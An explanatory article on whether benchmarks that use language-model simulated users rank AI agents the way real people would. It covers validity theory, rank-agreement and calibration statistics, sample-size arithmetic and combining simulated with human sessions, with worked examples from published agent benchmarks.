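# Do simulated-user benchmarks rank AI agents the way real people would?

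## What these benchmarks are and what it means for a ranking to be valid

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to do jobs for people through conversation. Some agents only chat, while others can also search a database, change an order or book a room. Developers compare agents by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark made of single questions with known answers is poorly suited to agents, because people seldom put everything they want into their first message and the agent has to find out the rest.

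Many benchmarks therefore put a second language model in the customer's place. This model, called the simulated user or simulator, receives a description of a person with a goal and writes that person's side of the conversation. The benchmark scores each agent, and a leaderboard lists the agents from best to worst. The scores alone can't show whether real people would put the agents in the same order.

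### One task from start to finish

In an invented example task, a traveller needs a hotel for one night. The task writer specifies that the room must be quiet, checkout must be no earlier than 2 pm, and the price must not exceed €120. These are hidden preferences, meaning that the simulator receives them but the agent doesn't. The simulator is also instructed to mention them only when the conversation calls for it. The agent has a hotel database, a booking tool and a page of the booking company's rules.

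The simulator opens with only "find me a hotel." The agent could book the best-reviewed room immediately, but suppose it first asks about the budget, and the simulator answers €120. Getting a user to reveal a preference, usually by asking, is called elicitation. The agent then suggests a room above a bar, and the simulator replies that the street looks lively for a weeknight. The agent takes the hint and finds a room on a back street for €110. It books the room without raising the checkout time, which is eleven, and the conversation ends.

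An all-or-nothing rule would score the agent zero because it met only two of the three conditions, while a rule with partial credit would give it two thirds. Some benchmarks use an automatic reward, a score that a program computes by rule. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version from customer-service tasks, in which the agent succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain all the required information. The program checks the messages by matching text. Other benchmarks use a rater model, a language model that grades the conversation or its result. Sometimes the simulator itself does the grading. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats playing the user and judging the agent as separate roles, because a model can resemble people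 in one and differ from them in the other.

The developer repeats this over, say, a hundred tasks and averages the scores. If agent A averages 62% and agent B 55%, A ranks above B.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. Each message from the simulator depends on its private information, its message style and the conversation so far. Each reply from the agent depends on the agent's own information and the same conversation. The two must have different information, or the agent could finish the task without talking to the simulator. Front-loading, where the simulator states most of the needed information in its first messages, weakens the test for a similar reason.

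Even the small hotel task tests several abilities. Preference inference is working out what a user wants from indirect evidence, as the agent did with the remark about the lively street. Policy following is keeping to the operator's rules, such as a rule against refunds on discounted rooms. Instruction compliance is doing what the user has explicitly asked, such as staying under €120 when the traveller sets that limit. A single percentage doesn't show which of these an agent is good at.

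### Why developers simulate the user

Teams test agents with simulated users mostly to save money and time. Dou and colleagues report costs per conversation for maths tutoring and document writing. With a simulator working from a detailed user profile (a description of a person's knowledge, preferences and style), a conversation cost $0.09 for tutoring and $0.10 for writing. With a paid participant, it cost $5.33 and $6.50, and took more than 20 minutes. Testing ten agents on a hundred tasks, with four attempts at each, requires 4,000 conversations. At those prices, they would cost about $400 with simulators and $21,000 to $26,000 with people, who would also need over 1,300 hours. The team would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the agents' instructions.

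Software teams change their agents so often that a controlled human study of every candidate would be far too slow. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes the usual practice as a cheap check before release. Simulators talk to each candidate agent, a rater model scores the transcripts, and the team promotes the agent with the higher score.

The other attraction of simulated users is repeatability, since people differ and the pool of participants changes from one study to the next. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of participants who took the same maths problem to the same assistant, and in 35% of the pairs one person reached the right answer while the other didn't. A simulator with a fixed set of profiles at least tests every agent with the same simulated users.

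That advantage lasts only as long as the simulator stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues kept one agent, GPT-4o, and changed only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A consistent simulator can also leave out variation between people, some of which is a nuisance for the experimenter but some of which a developer needs to know about. If an agent serves patient customers well and loses hurried ones, a benchmark full of patient simulated customers will miss this every time it is run.

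### Validity needs something to predict

Psychologists dealt with a version of this problem in aptitude and personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the familiar procedure in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Researchers give people the test, independently measure the outcome of interest (the criterion) for the same people, and compute the correlation between the two. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

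A developer who chooses an agent from a leaderboard is like an employer who chooses whom to hire by test score. The benchmark measures how agents do with a language model playing a traveller, and its score is useful if it predicts how they do with real travellers. Predictive validity is the extent to which it does. Cronbach and Meehl call validity "predictive" only when the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, and "concurrent" when the two measurements happen at about the same time. By that standard, a study that runs simulated and human conversations side by side tests concurrent validity, while comparing benchmark scores with records from agents already in service comes closer to testing predictive validity. In looser usage, "predictive" applies to any outcome measured separately from the benchmark, which covers both kinds of study.

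*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the strict sense to AI, where the test is whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. It also cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation, and only 15% combined the two. A paper with only one kind of measurement can't show whether the two agree, so there is less evidence on this than the number of benchmarks suggests. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a paper on measurement in computing systems, treats validity as a matter of degree, so we shouldn't expect a verdict of simply "valid" or "invalid".

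What should the criterion be? "Helps real people most" isn't a single measurement, and researchers have used at least five stand-ins for it:

- task success, by some objective check
- the user's own verdict on whether the task succeeded
- ratings of the conversation or of the finished product, often on a scale from 1 to 10
- what the user knows afterwards, as a test can show
- the satisfaction of people who use an agent in deployment

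User ratings and task success can rank agents differently. For example, agent A might ask the traveller nine questions and then book a room that meets every condition, while agent B asks one question and books an attractive room over a tram line. If the traveller is tired of questions and gives A a 5 and B a 9, B ranks higher by ratings even though A did better on the task. The traveller might also rate the agents differently after a night of hearing trams.

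Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service transcripts without knowing whether the tasks had succeeded. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the panel's approval was almost unrelated to success. The panel was reading other parties' conversations, so its ratings are an imperfect guide to how customers themselves would feel, particularly customers who later discover that a refund never came. Still, a benchmark that predicted this panel's ratings perfectly would have been almost useless for predicting whether a task had succeeded.

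Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to trust that rating over a test score. Similarly, a mismatch between a simulated score and human ratings doesn't necessarily mean the simulator is wrong. There is more reason to trust users' ratings than the psychiatrist's, though, because how a person felt about being helped is plausibly part of what helping them means.

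### Three claims that come apart

Defenders and critics of simulators often conflate three claims. The first is that the simulator behaves like a person. The second is calibration, which means that the agent's success rate with simulated users is close to its rate with real ones. The third is ranking agreement, which means that simulated and real users put the agents in the same order. Only ranking agreement addresses which agent to choose, and neither of the other claims guarantees it.

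A simulator can rank agents correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Bernard and Balog (2024) give a numerical example in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*. Two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users, 0.05 and 0.8 with one simulator, and 0.15 and 0.25 with another. Both simulators order the agents correctly, so either works for someone who only has to pick the better agent. But someone using the first simulator to decide whether the better agent is good enough to release would expect it to succeed four times in five, when it succeeds once in five with real users.

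Bernard and Balog therefore want the estimated rate to fall within some tolerance ε of the real one, but this doesn't guarantee the correct ranking either. Suppose two agents succeed with real users 60% and 62% of the time, and with simulated users 62% and 60%. Each estimate is off by only two points, but the ranking is reversed. If every estimate is within ε of the true rate, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only for agents whose true rates differ by more than 2ε, which is ten points when ε is five.

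Many real comparisons are closer than that. Among the 25 agent configurations that Bodhwani and colleagues tested, 30% of all pairs, and 55% of pairs in the top half, had automatic rewards less than ten points apart. Their simulator-and-rater gate reproduced the overall order with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Yet it ranked the agent with the lower reward higher in 31% of those close pairs, against less than 1% of widely separated pairs. The study compared the gate's rankings with automatic rewards, not real users' judgements, so the result doesn't show how people would have ranked the agents. But it does show that a high overall correlation can hide frequent mistakes about closely matched agents, which are the ones a developer is most likely to be choosing between.

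An error that affects all agents equally, such as adding ten points to every score, does not change their ranking, but an error that favours some agents over others can. In the traveller example, say agent A is good at asking questions, while agent B never asks but searches the database brilliantly. A wins with real travellers, because they volunteer little. If the simulated traveller instead mentions the quiet room, the late checkout and the price limit at the start, B gets the information it would have missed and may rank above A.

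Behaving like a person involves several different abilities. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, grades simulators at five levels, which range from whether a program can parse their output, through whether they take the same next step as a real shopper, to whether whole sessions end the way real ones do. A simulator can do well on single steps that each start from a recorded state, and still drift from real behavior when it has to continue from its own earlier choices.

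How much a simulator sounds like a customer is also a poor guide to its calibration. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulators with real participants, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for resemblance in communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. Yet GPT-4o had the smallest calibration error of the 16 simulators in the paper's main comparison, at about 10 percentage points. The margins of error overlap, so it may not be the best calibrated, but its unnatural style clearly didn't make its calibration worse. Bernard and Balog ran a more controlled test with five simulators that differed in patience and attitude. In six of ten comparisons, the simulators that behaved more like the reference users tended to be worse at estimating success. That evidence is weak because they judged which conversations had succeeded using a formula with admittedly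 somewhat arbitrary weights.

A simulator that behaves more like real users does not necessarily rank agents more accurately. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulator to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting its imperfect work. The agents' scores and ranks shifted, but three existing suites of tests for simulator quality failed to detect the change. They also used six simulators to rank nine agents, and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The simulator with the most accurate ranking was less lifelike than a rival on both of their measures of behaviour. Its ranking was only modestly better, with about six of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the wrong order, compared with about ten for the more lifelike simulator.

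## How agreement between a simulated and a human ranking is measured

Take two lists of the same agents, one ordered by scores with simulated users and the other by results with real people. The most direct comparison goes through the agents two at a time and checks whether both lists put the same one ahead. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let C be the number of pairs on which the lists agree, and D the number on which they disagree. Pairwise sign agreement is the share of pairs on which they agree, so called because the difference between the two agents' scores has the same sign in both lists:

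sign agreement = C / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's tau also subtracts the disagreements:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, tau is twice the sign agreement, minus one, so rankings that put 80% of pairs in the same order have a tau of 0.6.

Spearman's correlation uses places in the list instead of pairs. If d is the difference between an agent's places in the two lists, then, again without ties:

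ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Because of the squaring, one agent four places off costs as much as sixteen agents one place off.

Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated workbenches. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five robot controllers, A to E, in simulators and on real hardware. When the experimenters altered the lighting and sharpness of the scene, the real order was E, C, A, D, B, while a simulator called REALM gave C, E, B, A, D. Four controllers are one place off and one is two places off, so the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The lists disagree on three of the ten pairs, which makes the sign agreement 70% and tau 0.4. Because the same two lists score 0.7, 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the statistic, a tau from one study shouldn't be compared directly with a ρ from another.

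None of these statistics depends on how much better the misplaced agent really was. A rival simulator, SIMPLER, ranked the agents E, D, C, A, B, which gives a higher ρ of 0.7. But it placed D above C, and the published figures imply that C's real success rate was at least 17 percentage points higher. REALM's worst swap involved a gap of at most 12 points. The paper accounts for the size of these gaps with the mean maximum rank violation, which takes the largest real gap among the pairs that the simulator reversed for each controller, then averages over controllers. REALM's value is 0.046 and SIMPLER's is 0.102, so REALM does better on this measure. It is arguably the better measure for choosing an agent, since swapping two agents that are one point apart hardly matters.

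Each of these statistics needs a score for each agent, which doesn't have to be a success rate. Zhou and colleagues use a language model to label each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the agent's work. They add up an agent's acceptances and the sessions that users ended, subtract corrections and rejections, and divide by the number of labels. Then they compute Kendall's tau between the simulated and real rankings. The same model labels both sets of conversations, so a labelling error that favours one agent could affect both rankings and make them agree more than they should.

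### Calibration error

Calibration concerns the level of the scores. Seshadri and colleagues adapted their measure from one that checks whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They sort tasks into difficulty groups. In each group i they compare the agent's success rate with people, hᵢ, and its rate with simulated users, sᵢ, and they weight the gap by the group's share of human sessions, wᵢ:

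calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The absolute value keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Suppose a simulator overstates an agent's success rate by 15 points on easy tasks and understates it by 15 points on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The overall simulated success rate matches the human one, but the calibration error is 15 points. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators for agents to practise on, uses the same grouped measure. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reports the difference between the two overall success rates, which would be zero in this example.

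The way researchers group tasks can also affect the measured gap between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with a simulated user and grouped tasks by the number of successes, so the group's label is also its simulated success rate. But a task that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run still has a 17% chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% group, where people who attempt it will seem to do surprisingly well. Some of the gap in the extreme groups would therefore appear even if simulated and real users were identical. Measuring the simulated success rate with a fresh set of runs after the grouping would remove that part of the gap.

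A simulator that adds ten percentage points to every success rate has a calibration error of ten points for each agent, but it preserves the agents' order and the gaps between them. The inflation can't be uniform near the top of the scale, because agents with real rates of 93% and 97% can't both gain ten points. A simulator that inflates rates this much would leave those two nearly tied.

### How an order reverses

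Say agent A succeeds with 85% of users who front-load and with 50% of those who don't, while agent B succeeds with 80% and 65%. B is slightly worse when users supply everything at the start, but copes better when it has to ask. Their overall scores depend on the mix of users:

| Share of users who front-load | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| 75% | 76.25% | 76.25% |
| 40% | 64% | 71% |

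Agent A leads by 5 points among users who front-load, and agent B leads by 15 points among the rest. If p is the share of users who front-load, A is ahead overall only when 5p > 15(1 − p), which means p must be above 75%. If 90% of simulated users front-load but only 40% of real users do, the benchmark ranks A first even though B would score higher with real users. The simulator could imitate each kind of user perfectly and still reverse the ranking if it got the proportions wrong.

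When users stop front-loading, A loses 35 points and B loses 15. If both had lost the same number of points, A would have led by 5 points at every mix of users. The ranking can therefore reverse only if the agents respond differently to a change of user, but a difference in response doesn't guarantee a reversal. If B's rates were 70% and 45%, A would still lose more points than B (35 against 25), but it would lead at every mix.

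A study of one agent can't show whether a simulator ranks agents in the same order as people do, however carefully it measures calibration. Kantharuban and Mueller tested one agent, GPT-5.2, and they say that only human studies with several agents could show whether a well-calibrated simulator preserves that order.

### What can distort a correlation

With few agents, a correlation is very uncertain. The usual approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). It is designed for ordinary correlations between scores and is rougher for ranks. If n = 9, the number of agents Zhou and colleagues ranked, and r = 0.7, then z is 0.87 with a standard error of 0.41. Converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.93, so the simulator might be nearly useless or nearly perfect. Raising the lower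 end to 0.5 with the same observed correlation would take about 41 agents. With five agents, as in the robot comparison, a list in random order reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Noise in the scores pushes a correlation down. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between agents and not from chance. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, then:

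observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of simulated scores)

If agents' true success rates are centred near 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, running 100 human sessions per agent adds chance variation with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The reliability of the human scores is then 25/(25 + 24), or 0.51. With 1,000 simulated sessions per agent, the reliability of the simulated scores is 0.91. Even if the simulator's true rates matched the human ones perfectly, the two sets of scores would show a correlation of only 0.68. A reader might conclude that the simulator was mediocre, when the low correlation was due to chance, mostly from having too few human sessions.

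A wider spread in the agents' true success rates raises the correlation without making the simulator more accurate. If a simulator misestimates each agent's success rate by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.97 when the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 5. In both cases, the simulator correctly orders two agents that are really 2 points apart only about 61% of the time. Adding a few obsolete agents that every simulator would rank last therefore raises the correlation. The 0.94 that Bodhwani and colleagues reported, alongside frequent errors on close pairs, fits this pattern. A study meant to help people choose among leading agents should report sign agreement separately for close pairs.

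### Correlations over conversations, groups and agents

Researchers also compute correlations over different things, and the results can disagree completely. Here are invented success rates for two agents on easy and hard tasks:

| | A, easy | A, hard | B, easy | B, hard | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 90% | 30% | 85% | 25% | 60% | 55% |
| With simulated users | 85% | 25% | 90% | 30% | 55% | 60% |

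Across the four groups of tasks, the correlation between human and simulated success is 0.99, because agents succeed less often on the hard tasks with both kinds of user. Yet the simulator ranks the agents in the wrong order. A correlation across groups of tasks mostly shows that the simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones, and correlations across groups of users have the same problem. Only a correlation across agents, with one point per agent, is evidence about the ranking.

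A correlation over single conversations can also understate how well a simulator ranks agents. The outcome of one conversation depends heavily on chance and on the user, so the correlation may be weak even when the simulator is good. Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time and agent B 60%, with both simulated and human users. The outcome of one simulated conversation then helps little in predicting the outcome of one with a person, but the simulated scores still put A first when averaged over thousands of conversations. A ranking can therefore be right even if the correlation over conversations is low. A high correlation supports the ranking only if the analysis has first removed the differences between tasks. The conversation-level correlation is useful instead for working out how many human sessions the simulated ones can replace.

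### How many human sessions a ranking needs

Testing a simulator's ranking requires a human ranking that is itself trustworthy. For two agents with success rates near p, the number of human sessions per agent needed to detect a gap Δ is roughly:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of sessions needed. With p at 60%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 380 sessions per agent, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,500.

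Comparing two agents that are 5 points apart would take about 3,000 human conversations, which would cost about $16,000 to $19,500 at the $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation in the study by Dou and colleagues. Human datasets are usually smaller. Kantharuban and Mueller's main evaluation uses 483 human conversations, all with one agent. If the original experimenters had split them between two agents, they could have reliably detected only a gap of at least 12 or 13 points.

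Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of sessions needed, because it removes some of the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. If the two agents' outcomes on a task have a correlation of 0.3, the number falls by 30%, to about 1,050 sessions each. Comparing more agents and reusing tasks both increase it. Nine agents make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce nearly two spurious differences on average. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions on the same task are not, so 1,500 sessions spread over 18 tasks give a less precise estimate of performance on new tasks than 1,500 sessions on 1,500 tasks.

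### Adding simulated sessions to human ones

Simulated sessions cost little, but running more of them doesn't remove bias. In the front-loading example, the simulator showed A ahead by 3 points when B was ahead by 7, so its estimate of the difference was off by 10 points. More simulated sessions would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends abandoning the simulation if the estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, because no sample size will fix it. For surveys, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) treats a model's answers as equivalent to those of a limited number of people and caps the simulated sample accordingly.

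Simulated sessions can nevertheless make a human study more precise. Suppose that n people each attempt a different task with an agent, and that simulated users attempt the same n tasks and a great many others from the same pool. Let Ȳ be the human success rate, S̄ the simulated rate on the n shared tasks, and M the simulated rate over the whole pool. The combined estimate is:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(M − S̄)

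If the n tasks happened to be easy, simulated users will probably have done well on them too. S̄ is then above M, and the second term lowers the estimated human rate to compensate. The weight λ sets the size of this correction. Over many random draws of tasks, M − S̄ averages zero however biased the simulator is, so the estimate stays centred on the true human rate. This holds for each agent separately, so even a simulator that favours agent A doesn't bias the comparison.

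The gain depends on how well simulated outcomes track human ones, task by task. With so many simulated sessions that M is effectively known, the variance of the estimate is:

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n

where Y and S are the human and simulated outcomes on a single task. The best choice of λ is Cov(Y, S)/Var(S), and substituting it leaves Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between Y and S. The variance has fallen by the factor 1 − r², and so has the number of human sessions needed for a given precision. An r of 0.5 saves a quarter of them.

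Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or the method of control variates, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the logic to survey sampling in the 1980s and 1990s. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, give a variance formula that also covers a limited supply of simulated data. In the simplest case, N additional simulated sessions multiply r² by N/(n + N). Starting from 1,500 human sessions per agent, the requirement becomes:

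| Correlation r per task | Unlimited simulated sessions | Five extra simulated sessions per human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,410 | 1,420 |
| 0.5 | 1,130 | 1,190 |
| 0.7 | 770 | 890 |
| 0.9 | 290 | 490 |

The weight λ has to suit the simulator. The original version of the method fixes λ at 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the mean gap between human and simulated outcomes. If the two kinds of outcome are equally variable and have correlation r, this multiplies the variance by 2 − 2r, so the estimate is less precise than one from human sessions alone whenever r is below 0.5.

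A realistic correlation for conversations with agents may be about 0.24, judging from a study by Kantharuban and Mueller. They paired each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task, and gave the simulator a persona drawn from that person's own transcript. Their best macro-F1 for matching successes and failures was 0.62. When the human and simulated success rates are equal, the correlation is twice the macro-F1 minus one, or 0.24 here. The two rates differed moderately in the study, but this barely changes the result. At that correlation, simulated sessions would reduce the number of human sessions needed by about 6%. Averaging several simulated conversations per task should raise the correlation somewhat by removing some of the simulator's randomness.

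People's unpredictability also limits how many human sessions a simulator can save. In the maths sessions of Dou and colleagues, the two participants in a pair got different results 35% of the time. If about 60% of such sessions succeed, two people's outcomes on the same problem have a correlation of only 0.27. A perfect simulator that knew the problem but nothing about the person could then save at most 27% of human sessions. This figure is rough because it is based on only 34 pairs, but it suggests that better simulators alone won't save 80% of sessions.

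Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the method in neighbouring fields. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired 60 real trials of a robot arm with simulated ones and added hundreds more simulated trials. They needed just over 25% fewer real trials when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and just over 20% fewer when it was 0.59. In a third setting the correlation was about −0.05 and they saved nothing. The 1 − r² rule would have allowed savings of 52% and 35% in the first two cases. They fixed the weight at 1 and used intervals guaranteed to hold in small samples, and both choices reduced precision somewhat.

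Results for human behaviour have been more modest. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe an experiment that combined 100,000 model predictions with 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. In two large surveys, the gain was up to 14%. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) is closer to agent benchmarks because it estimates how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, but it simulates the rater rather than the user.

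Benomar and colleagues simulate users, giving each a persona built from a real person's rating history. The simulated users rate films, jokes, music or books, and the experimenters test which of two items people rate higher on average. The method cut the human sample by up to 30%. Agent benchmarks may well gain less, because rating a joke is much simpler than holding a ten-turn conversation about a refund, where a small early difference can change all the later turns.

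They also propose a cruder method that needs only the simulator's guess about which of two options is better. An ordinary test splits its 5% false-alarm rate equally between the two directions. Theirs gives more of it to the direction the simulator predicts, for example 3.75% against 1.25%. The comparison of two agents 5 points apart would then need about 1,320 human sessions per agent instead of about 1,500 if the simulator's order is right, but about 1,820 if it is wrong. In their experiments, using the simulated direction helped with film ratings but could hurt with jokes, where the predictions were noisier.

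## What a benchmark score rewards: inferring preferences, following policy or obeying instructions

An agent can fail a simulated user at several points. In the hotel example, it never learned about the late checkout. It could also have heard a hint and misread it, understood the hint and booked the wrong room anyway, or booked the right room by breaking one of the company's rules. For one hidden preference, the chance of success is a product of four probabilities:

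success = P(revealed) × P(understood) × P(acted on) × P(policy kept)

Each probability applies to the conversations that passed the earlier steps, so the steps don't have to be independent. The formula leaves out lucky guesses, which matter a good deal.

Suppose we combine the first two steps into "finds out the preference" and compare two agents:

| | Finds out the preference | Keeps to policy | Acts correctly | Score |
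|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.567 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.567 |

Both agents score 0.567 on the benchmark. A would lead by 0.81 to 0.63 in a job with no operator rules, and B would lead by the same margin if users stated all their wishes at the start. A developer who sees only the 0.567 can't tell which agent suits which job, so it matters which of these steps a benchmark tests.

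### Policy and instructions in customer service

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer service for an online shop or an airline. The simulated customer receives a script that the agent can't see. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop's written policy and its database allow only one correct outcome. The agent scores 1 if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. Otherwise it scores 0.

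The agent has to get Mei's preference from her, but the script states her wishes plainly and the simulator is free to say them outright. The task writers also ran trials with an agent and rewrote the script until they were confident that it allowed only one outcome. Most of the difficulty is therefore in using the database, doing everything the customer asks and following policy. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o in the shop, about 55% involved a wrong detail in an action or wrong information given to the customer. Wrong decisions, such as misapplying a rule, made up 25%, and 19% were requests that the agent only partly completed.

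In 2024, GPT-4o had the best scores of 12 models, at 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Yao and colleagues also ran two of the models without the policy document:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, with policy | 61.2% | 20.0% | 41.2 points |
| Shop, without policy | 56.8% | 14.5% | 42.3 points |
| Airline, with policy | 33.2% | 10.8% | 22.4 points |
| Airline, without policy | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 points |

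Without the policy document, GPT-4o's lead almost vanished on the airline tasks but didn't shrink on the shop tasks. So GPT-4o ranked first in the two halves of the benchmark for different reasons. The document also explains the databases and procedures, so removing it tests more than obedience to rules. An agent can also break the policy and still score 1, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

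One argument for this design is that following policy is often part of useful service. In the shop, an agent can make only one exchange per order. GPT-4o once exchanged a single item straight away, which left the customer unable to exchange the second. Customers can't be expected to know such a rule, so the agent helps them by knowing it. An agent also helps by not granting a refund that the company would later reverse.

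The reply is weaker when a rule protects only the operator. An airline that forbids changes to its cheapest tickets has good reason to want an agent that refuses to make them, but the refusal doesn't help the traveller. Policy following belongs in the score if the developer is choosing an agent for that airline, but much less if the question is which agent helps users most. For a personal assistant with no operator's rules to follow, a benchmark lead that depends on reading an airline's policy is almost irrelevant.

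Users' ratings may not reward a correct refusal either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised average satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but made no such difference when refusals were frequent. Those refusals concerned questions the AI couldn't answer, so the result may not apply to refusals based on a shop's rules. If it does, a good explanation can make customers more satisfied in a way that checking the final database doesn't measure.

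### Asking, waiting and guessing

Travel planning in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) involves no company policy, so hidden preferences matter more. The simulated traveller starts by giving basic trip details but not its preferences. A language model then sorts each of the agent's messages by type. If the agent asks a concrete question about something the traveller cares about, the traveller hints at the preference, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when it wants a direct flight. If the question is vague, such as whether the traveller has any preferences for the car, the traveller asks the agent to be more specific.

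After three turns in a row without a successful question, the simulator reveals one of the remaining preferences at random, so an agent can also learn preferences by waiting. Qwen3-8B, a small model, received about 18% of the preferences this way and only 11% by asking. The agent earns 1 point for the cheapest suitable option, 0.8 for another suitable one and nothing for an unsuitable one. The standard setting deducts nothing for extra turns.

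In July 2025, GPT-4o came first with 0.329, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.317 and Claude 4 Sonnet with 0.307. Claude drew out the most preferences by asking, 26% against 24% for each of the other two, but came third because the score depends on the final choice and agents didn't always use what they had learned.

Guessing also earns points. A successful search returns three suitable options, ten unsuitable ones and five useless ones, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. An agent that discarded the useless options and chose at random among the other 13 would average 0.20. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models scored 0.21. They also lost points through failed searches, so they may have inferred some preferences, but their scores are little evidence of it. When Qian and colleagues let agents submit several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, even though the share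 of preferences revealed fell from 27% to 15%.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) try to separate discovering a preference from following one the user has already stated. Their simulated user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. For example, a visitor to Mumbai who avoids spicy food mentions it only when asked a relevant question. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions on its third turn, while Qwen2.5-7B spent its early turns on regional dishes and reached the subject on its fifth.

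After each exchange, the agent writes a complete answer, and a rater model checks it against all the user's preferences. The conversation ends in success once an answer satisfies them all. In the question-answering and summarising tasks, the agent fails if it doesn't do this within ten turns. In October 2025, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, all four agents succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

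Ten attempts make lucky answers more likely. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of fitting by accident, at least one would fit 89% of the time. Successive answers to one question resemble each other, so the real effect must be smaller, but it could still inflate agents' scores on topics where a sensible general answer suits most people. The most common errors came after agents had discovered a preference. They lost track of it later in the conversation or applied it only in part, so better questions alone wouldn't fix these errors.

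### What an agent should infer and what it should ask

An agent that knows its user shouldn't need to ask about everything. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone-operating agents a log of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user, along with 130 incomplete requests. If the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, the log shows which restaurant but not the time or party size. The task writers labelled every missing detail as either inferable from the log or available only by asking. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) also gives agents a log and hides the user's profile, but Ning and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate the two kinds of detail.

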